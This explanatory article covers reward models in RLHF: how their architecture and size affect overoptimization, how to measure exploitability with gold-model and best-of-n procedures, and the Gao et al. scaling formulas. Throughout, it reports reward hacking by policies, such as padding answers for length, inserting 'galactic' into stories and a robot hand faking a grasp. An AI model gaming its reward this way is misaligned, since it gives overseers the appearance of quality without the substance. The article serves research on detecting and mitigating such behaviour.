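# How a Reward Model's Size and Architecture Affect How Easily It Is Exploited

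## What a reward model is made of and how a policy exploits it

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how much people would like the response. Developers use that number to train language models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the three steps of this procedure. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

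In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and such checks have become the standard reward. A program can't check a counselling reply or a short story in this way. For such open-ended tasks, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models fitted to human preferences remain valuable because they can capture qualities that are hard to list as criteria. But a reward model's score only approximates what people want. Training can raise the score without improving the responses, or while making them worse, and how easily this happens may depend on the reward model's design.

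### From text to a score

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the response "Paris". The software joins the two into one text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a special token that marks the end.

The tokens go into the backbone, a pretrained language model such as Llama or Qwen. The backbone represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, each time mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's list after the final layer is called its hidden state. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, a hidden state holds 2,048 numbers. An ordinary language model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI's researchers removed the layer that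 does this conversion and had the network output one number instead (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The model produces a hidden state for every token, but the score needs only one vector, so the builder has to choose a rule, called pooling, for getting one vector from many. The standard choice is the hidden state of the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only this hidden state can draw on the whole text. The hidden state at "capital", for example, cannot contain anything about "Paris", which comes later. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe for such models discards the outputs at all other tokens, both in training and in use. Encoder models, which process text in both directions, can use a special classification token instead, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic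 AI* (2026) notes.

The last part is the head, a small layer that turns the pooled vector into the score. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. For example, if the hidden state had three numbers instead of 2,048, a hidden state of (2, 1, 0.4) with weights of (0.5, −1, 2) and $b = 0$ would give a score of 1 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.8. The weights start out random and training adjusts them. The formula doesn't limit how high or low the score can be.

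The head keeps only the hidden state's position along the direction of $w$ and discards everything else the backbone has computed about the response. Two responses whose hidden states differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$ get the same score, however different they look to a reader. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this kind of compression as central to their explanation of why policies exploit rewards, since a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

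### Learning the score from comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each containing a prompt, a response that a person chose and a response that the person rejected. One ranking can supply many comparisons. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons.

To learn scores from choices, the builder needs a formula that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a statement about scores:

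$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the higher-scoring response, a difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

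$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. The size of its slope equals the probability the model gives to the rejected response, so badly misordered pairs change the weights much more than pairs ordered correctly by a wide margin. The loss doesn't account for why a person chose a response, so using any feature that helps predict the choice lowers it, whether or not the person cared about that feature.

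Only differences in score matter, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. Adding a different constant for each prompt also changes nothing, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Researchers have to fix the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero.

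### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights over many rounds of writing, scoring and updating. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes responses more likely when they score higher than a second, learned network predicted and less likely when they score lower. It also clips the objective to discourage large changes in a single update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), omits the second network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The undetermined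 constant for each prompt cancels out in best-of-n and GRPO because both compare responses to the same prompt.

Either way, the optimized policy ends up writing different text from the one it started as. The usual measure of how different is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

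The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies are 0 nats apart, and at 1 nat the responses are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{init}}$. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from $n$ alone, without sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.6 nats for $n = 4$, 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$. The divergence grows slowly because best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy already produces.

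Developers often subtract a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the initial model from the reward, so that a change to the policy must raise the score by more than it raises the penalty. The rationale is that a reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. KL divergence is a crude measure, though, because it reflects how much the policy has changed but not whether it has improved. For example, a policy that switched to British spelling throughout would increase its KL divergence without becoming better or worse.

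### How a policy exploits the score

Length is the standard example. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Annotators may also come to associate length with quality without noticing it, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests. Either way, length helps predict which response a person chose, so the reward model learns to use it.

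Suppose a reward model learns to give 2 points for each grade of real quality and 1 point for every 100 words. This formula might predict human choices rather well on ordinary answers. But a policy can gain a point either by writing an answer that is half a grade better or by adding 100 words of padding, which is easier. The reward model then predicts that 73% of judgements would favour the padded answer over the unpadded one, although the padding doesn't help the reader. Best-of-n will pick the wordier of two equally good drafts, and reinforcement learning will train the policy to write wordier answers.

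Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced this chain in real systems. The preference data favoured longer answers, the reward models gave longer answers higher scores, and the policies wrote longer answers after PPO. They acknowledge that length can be a legitimate thing to optimize, since a longer answer may well be more informative. But the link between length and quality held for the answers in the training data, and Wang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which strong optimization pushes the policy towards outputs that the training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Some of the features that policies find are much odder than length. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories with only a reward model to guide it, almost all of its stories came to contain the word "galactic".

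The proxy is the reward model that a policy is optimized against. Overoptimization happens when optimization keeps raising the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring true quality is expensive, so experiments often use a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy scores even on entirely new prompts, because the problem is that the score doesn't measure true quality accurately.

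In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all stochastic policies, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and therefore useless as a guide. Unhackable pairs do exist over restricted sets of policies, but a language model has an enormous range of things it might learn to write. In practice, exploitability is a matter of degree. It depends on how much optimization it takes before the reward model's score rises without a rise in true quality, and on how large the gap between them becomes. The two need not go together, since a reward model could fail early but mildly, or late but badly.

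### The builder's choices

The most visible choice is size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of openly described reward models, ranges from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. A larger backbone may distinguish a thorough answer from a padded one when a smaller backbone detects only that both are long. It also has more capacity to learn accidental patterns in the data, and it requires more compute at every training step because the reward model must score every response the policy generates.

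Reward models also differ in how much of the network is trained. *CRISP* (2026) trains both the backbone and the head. *OR Else* (2026) freezes the backbone and trains only a head of about a million parameters. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the backbone, together with a full scoring layer. Training the whole network lets the backbone reshape its hidden states around whatever predicts the choices in the data, including accidental features. Freezing the backbone preserves what it learned in pretraining, but the head can then use only distinctions that the hidden states already encode.

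A linear head computes the score as a weighted sum of features, so each further unit of a feature adds the same amount, however much of it is already present. *OR Else* uses a head with a hidden layer, which can combine features or let the score level off as a feature increases, but may also fit quirks of the training pairs. The pooling method may matter too. If the score depends only on the last token's hidden state, it might be sensitive to how the response ends. Averaging over all tokens would spread the dependence across the text, but might dilute a single serious error.

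A builder can also drop the scalar head and use a language model as a judge. In *GRAM* (2025), the model reads two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B" for the better one. Other judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Reasoning could catch a false claim that a scalar head would miss, but it also gives the policy a new way to exploit the judge, by writing text that sways its reasoning.

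Finally, several reward models can form an ensemble, which combines their scores into one. An ensemble is harder to exploit than any single member if the members make different mistakes, because a response that one member overrates will score lower with the others. But members trained on the same comparisons may all reward length, and combining their scores then removes little of the error.

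## How to measure exploitability when comparing designs

To compare how easily two reward models can be exploited, a researcher has to optimize against both and track true quality. Human ratings would be expensive, because the researcher needs to estimate quality at many stages of optimization, and neighbouring stages differ so little that each estimate takes many ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold model both to label the comparisons that the proxies train on and to grade the responses that optimization produces.

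### The gold-model procedure

1. Choose a gold model. It should be much larger than the proxies, to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the procedure with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters.

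2. Label pairs of responses. The starting policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold score counts as chosen. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons in this way and held back a tenth for testing. Such labels are perfectly consistent, whereas human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues also made a version of their data with 25% of the labels flipped.

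3. Train proxies that differ in one design choice, such as size, and share everything else, including the data. Two training runs of the same design can differ by chance, so each design needs several runs with different random seeds.

4. Optimize the same starting policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning or both. At each stage, record the average proxy score and the average gold score of the responses.

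5. Put the scores on a common scale and plot both against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled each proxy so that its predicted preference probabilities fitted the gold model's as closely as possible. Without these steps the distance between the two curves would depend on arbitrary units.

On such a plot, overoptimization begins where the gold curve stops rising and the proxy curve doesn't.

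Using the same training settings for every design could put some at a disadvantage. A small head on a frozen backbone, for example, may need a different learning rate from a fully trained network. It seems fairer to tune each design separately on held-out comparisons and then optimize against the best version of each.

### Best-of-n: the KL formula and the estimator

Best-of-n is the simplest optimizer for such a comparison because its KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, depends only on $n$. For n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, the divergence is 10.0 nats.

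The formula follows from the ranks of the responses. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's responses that score below it. The rank of a single random response has a uniform distribution. The best of $n$ responses ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

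$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. Any two proxies therefore give the same KL at the same $n$, whatever their design, so their curves can be compared point by point.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie, which fails when a policy often writes exactly the same response. For instance, if the policy gives the top-scoring answer half the time, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore lists the formula as a bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows cases in which the true divergence levels off and proposes a different estimator. The error should be small for responses several paragraphs long,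 since each has a tiny probability, but it could matter for one-word answers.

Large values of $n$ require a lot of computing. Coste and colleagues stopped at $n = 12,500$, or 8.4 nats, where generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. The obvious way to estimate the gold score at a given $n$ would be to draw $n$ responses, record the gold score of the one the proxy scores highest, and repeat with fresh responses, then do the same for every other value of $n$.

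*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering system that searches the web, gives a method that reuses one pool of responses. The researcher draws $N$ responses to a prompt, scores them all with both models and sorts them by proxy score, from $S_1$ (lowest) to $S_N$ (highest). Response $S_i$ wins a random subset of size $n$ if the subset contains it and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. Counting such subsets gives the weight of each response in the average:

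$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, G(S_i)$$

Here $G$ is the gold score. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because it is the exact mean over all subsets of size $n$.

Take a pool of four responses with proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The proxy's favourite is a mediocre response that it overrates. For n = 2 the weights on the top three responses are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the same calculation for each $n$ gives a small overoptimization curve:

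| n | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

When n is close to N, the estimate for each prompt depends on a few responses, so the right-hand end of a curve is noisier than the rest and needs many prompts. The pool comes from the fixed starting policy, so every proxy can score the same responses and the gold model has to score them only once. With reinforcement learning, by contrast, each proxy needs its own training run, and the researcher has to estimate the KL divergence from samples.

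### Which quantities to compare

Three numbers summarize a pair of curves. The peak gold score is the highest true quality reached by optimizing against the proxy. The KL at the peak is the amount of optimization possible before more of it lowers true quality. The gap between proxy and gold scores at a fixed KL is the amount by which the proxy overestimates the improvement, and Gao and colleagues interpret it as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy.

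Different measures can rank the same designs differently. Suppose design A reaches a gold score of 0.9 at 4 nats and then falls steeply, while design B reaches only 0.8, at 8 nats, and stays nearly flat. A builder who knows when to stop should choose A. A builder without a gold model usually can't see the peak, and may prefer B because its gold score drops less if optimization goes too far. A late peak doesn't by itself make a design better, since the gold curve of a proxy with almost random scores would hardly rise, leaving little gain to lose.

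KL distance is a fair basis for comparing designs only when they are tested with the same optimizer. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, best-of-n ended at 8.4 nats, while some PPO runs went past 150. A proxy that peaks at 30 nats under PPO is therefore not necessarily harder to exploit than one that peaks at 6 nats under best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two optimizers looked much more alike.

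*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) condenses the result into one ratio, the gold-score gain from optimizing against the proxy divided by the gain from optimizing directly against the gold model with the same settings. If optimizing against the proxy raises the gold score by 0.3 and optimizing against the gold model raises it by 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means that the policy ended up with a lower gold score than it started with.

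Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use the area between the curves:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $f$ and $g$ are smooth curves fitted to the gold and proxy scores, and $k$ is the largest distance tested. If the curves coincide, γ is 0. The measure covers the whole run, so a lucky result at one value of $n$ has little effect. However, it can't distinguish a proxy that fails early and mildly from one that fails late and badly.

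### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

All of this is laborious, so developers usually report accuracy, which is much easier to measure. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. But models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. The ten models also differed only in label noise, so the correlation may well be weaker among models that differ in architecture.

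Kim and colleagues tested a more varied group of 14 publicly available reward models. They chose mathematics because correctness is an objective measure of quality. For each of 500 problems they drew 1,024 solutions from a policy, which takes the optimization to 5.9 nats, and computed γ twice, once against a gold reward model and once against correctness. They then checked how well benchmark scores predicted γ. For a policy specialized in mathematics, scores on comparisons built like those in RewardBench's mathematics section accounted for 1.5% of the variation in γ measured against the gold model and 3.2% of the variation in γ measured against correctness. For a general-purpose policy, they accounted for about 1% of both.

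InternLM2-20B-reward and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project both scored 95.1% on the RewardBench-style comparisons, but when each picked the best of 64 solutions, the InternLM2 model's picks were correct 41.6% of the time and the OpenAssistant model's 26.2%. In the RewardBench-style comparisons, people wrote the correct solutions, which averaged 219 tokens, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the wrong ones, which tended to ramble. A reward model could therefore score well just by favouring shorter solutions. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the correct solutions step by step, raising their average length to 407 tokens. The InternLM2 model's score fell to 84.2% and the OpenAssistant model's to 20.2%, far below chance.

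The most predictive of the 16 test designs that Kim and colleagues tried used three correct and three incorrect solutions to each problem, drawn from many different language models, and gave a reward model credit only if it scored every correct solution above every incorrect one. This design accounted for 84–94% of the variation in γ. But the tests that correlated most closely with γ were not the best predictors of results after PPO, and Kim and colleagues warn against treating γ as a target in itself. All the models had 20 billion parameters or fewer, and there is less evidence outside mathematics. For code, the approach predicted best-of-n results better than existing benchmarks did, but for safety its relationship with best-of-n results was not statistically significant.

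Accuracy can mislead just as badly with judges that write out their reasoning. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately against two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The judges scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

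One reason for these failures is that accuracy weights all mistakes equally, although optimization exploits particular ones. Under PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs whose better response ranked near the top, where training pushes the policy. It is less clear whether the test responses should come from the policy itself. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that models accurate on other systems' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, however, found that drawing test responses only from the policy slightly improved predictions for PPO but worsened them for best-of-n.

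### Slow learning under an accurate reward model

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor training signal. The reason is visible in the update rule for a very simple policy, which Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\bigl[r(y) - \bar{r}\,\bigr]$$

The policy computes the probability of response $y$ from its logit. The response's current probability is $\pi(y)$, its reward is $r(y)$, and the policy's average reward is $\bar r$. If the responses that the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same reward, $r(y) - \bar r$ is close to zero for each of them and the policy barely changes, even if the rewards rank the responses in exactly the right order.

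Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance of a response's score from the mean for its prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\bigl(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\bigr)^2\right]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising true reward than one that gets almost every comparison wrong.

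Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Five proxies, trained on different mixtures of data, correctly ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order, which kept its accuracy at 100% but gave it a variance of 0.11. True reward rose much more slowly under this perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even raised true reward more than training on the gold model itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other systems' responses. The negative correlation comes from a handful of models, one of which was built to be accurate but raise true reward slowly, so it doesn't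 mean that accuracy is harmful in general. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The proxies lost their early advantage with longer training, as true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall. High variance in the scores speeds up learning of whatever the scores favour. In a further experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance with every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score, without a matching rise in true reward.

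Slow learning can look like robustness when comparing designs. After 1,000 training steps, a low-variance proxy may show no overoptimization simply because the policy has hardly moved. A KL penalty makes this worse, because a penalty of fixed size restrains the policy more when the differences in reward are small. Plotting against KL instead of training steps removes much of the problem, as does setting the penalty to zero, which Gao and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Best-of-n avoids it altogether, since squeezing the scores together doesn't change which response ranks first. Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that worked best for one starting policy was not always the best for another, so a ranking of designs established with one policy should be checked with a second.

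Under the same update rule, a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because $\pi(y)$ multiplies the whole expression. Shang and colleagues prove this for their simple policies, but their guarantee covers only responses whose probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so it is least useful for the long runs where exploitation is most likely. They also show that an error can help, as when a low score for a common but mediocre response keeps the policy from settling on it. Versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

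### What the gold model misses, and how to check it

The gold-model procedure detects exploitation only where the gold and proxy models disagree. If both overrate confident answers, the policy can become increasingly confident while both models' scores rise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and models with similar pretraining are especially likely to share errors. The gold model's design may also bias a comparison. For example, a proxy with a linear head might more easily reproduce labels from a gold model that also has a linear head.

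Optimization can also exploit errors in the gold model itself, as has happened when a language model served as the gold judge. Kim and colleagues could measure this risk because their problems had known answers. Their gold model was the one that picked correct solutions most often in best-of-64. But when they treated it as a proxy and compared it with actual correctness, its γ was still 0.42 for one policy and 0.44 for the other. Another reward model tested only against this gold model could look better than it was if it shared the gold model's errors.

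Labels can also differ from what people want, because human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to meet their wishes. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Experiments with a gold model leave out this kind of error because they define the gold model's labels as correct. The gold curve is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of true quality, and a difference between two designs is more credible than the absolute height of either curve.

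The simplest check is to score the same responses with a second evaluator that was not used in training. *WebGPT* used a validation reward model trained on a separate portion of the human comparisons. This model's scores predicted human preferences well for values of $n$ up to 64, but *WebGPT* predicts that they would become too optimistic at larger values, as the optimization began to exploit the validation model too. Bai and colleagues (2022) applied a similar two-model test to reinforcement learning. Separate data protects against errors specific to one training set, but not against biases that both models inherit from the same backbone. A second evaluator from a different model family offers more protection, and if the two evaluators rank the designs differently, the ranking isn't reliable.

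Tasks with checkable answers provide a measure that writing style cannot affect, but they cover only some of the uses of reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) combine such tasks with a large set of human preferences to predict how good a policy a reward model will produce, because they consider a full training run for every candidate too expensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished policy with fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

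Human ratings remain the most direct check, and they are needed at only three points on the curve: the starting policy, the peak in the gold score and the end of the run. Raters could compare responses from these points without knowing which is which. If they prefer responses from the end of the run to those from the peak, the gold score peaked in the wrong place. If they like responses from the peak no better than those from the starting policy, the rise in the gold score came from exploitation.

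## Choosing the size of the reward model

Gao and colleagues used the gold-model procedure mainly to study size. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, labelled by the 6-billion-parameter gold model. They also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance. They then optimized the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each remaining proxy. In general, the gold score rose at first and later fell. With larger proxies, it peaked higher and began to fall later.

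For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 responses. Out of 100, its top choice was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which the gold model scored far lower. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes damaging cars. The gold model scored that sentence slightly above "A sponge", so the gold model's scores are sometimes wrong too. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, and smooth curves appear only when the results are averaged over many prompts.

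### Two formulas for the gold score

Two short formulas fit the averaged curves, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how steeply the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the curve bends downwards. Each formula has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and their values are not comparable between the two optimizers.

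The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence because a small change to the starting policy raises the reward in proportion to the change, but raises the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the change, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward should therefore grow roughly linearly with $d$ early in training, and it did in their experiments.

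Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes, since its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite. They settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and only then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the formula predicted the gold scores well.

With best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, and $\beta$ falls as the proxy grows. With reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fits every size, and only $\beta$ falls. The trends are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowers $\beta$ by about the same amount. The decline must presumably flatten at some point, because a negative $\beta$ would mean that no amount of optimization could do harm.

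### Where the gold score peaks

The formulas show how much a fall in $\beta$ is worth. For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of $d = \alpha/2\beta$, though one figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives this value as the maximum score. The gold score returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

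For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}.$$

Here the gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence.

Suppose, using invented coefficients, that $\alpha$ is 1 for two reward models and $\beta$ is 0.20 for the smaller one and 0.16 for the larger one. Under best-of-n, the gold score reaches a peak of 1.25 at about $n = 1{,}400$ with the smaller model and 1.56 at about $n = 47{,}000$ with the larger one.

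| n | KL (nats) | Gold gain, β = 0.20 | Gold gain, β = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 47,000 | 9.8 | 1.17 | 1.56 |

Cutting $\beta$ by one fifth raises the peak by a quarter, but almost all of the benefit comes at values of $n$ that few developers would pay for. A developer who draws 16 responses per prompt gains 7% from the larger model and might reasonably decide it isn't worth the cost.

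Reinforcement learning routinely moves a policy much further than best-of-n does, so the difference matters more there. With $\alpha = 1$ again, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, also a cut of one fifth, raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats. A developer could then train for much longer before the policy started to get worse.

### Selecting for noise and leaving familiar ground

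To explain why a larger model would have a smaller $\beta$, Gao and colleagues use Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They draw on a classification of several ways this can happen and connect two of them to the two coefficients.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. A response with a very high proxy score is then likely to be both good and lucky. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

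$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the variance of quality is three times that of the noise, quality accounts for 0.75 of the variance in scores. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. The other half point is noise, which the optimizer selected along with the quality.

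Noise of this kind makes the proxy score too optimistic, but it can't make the gold score peak and then fall. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. Since the measured gold scores do fall, either the noise has a distribution that the formula doesn't allow or something else is causing the fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as answers longer than any it was trained on.

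They therefore attribute the downward bend, and so $\beta$, mostly to failures on unfamiliar responses, and the difference between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$ to noise. If so, the fall in $\beta$ means that larger reward models generalize better to responses far from their training data. This interpretation of the fitted curves is plausible, but nobody in this experiment measured how unfamiliar the responses were or checked which mistakes the larger proxies had stopped making.

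Developers can collect new comparisons from the partly trained policy, fit a new reward model to them and continue training, so that responses unfamiliar to the old reward model become familiar to the new one. If the coefficients stay the same in each round and the distances add up, $k$ rounds raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. This gain is proportional to $\beta$, which is larger for small reward models, so they should benefit more from fresh data than large ones. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula and left testing it to future work.

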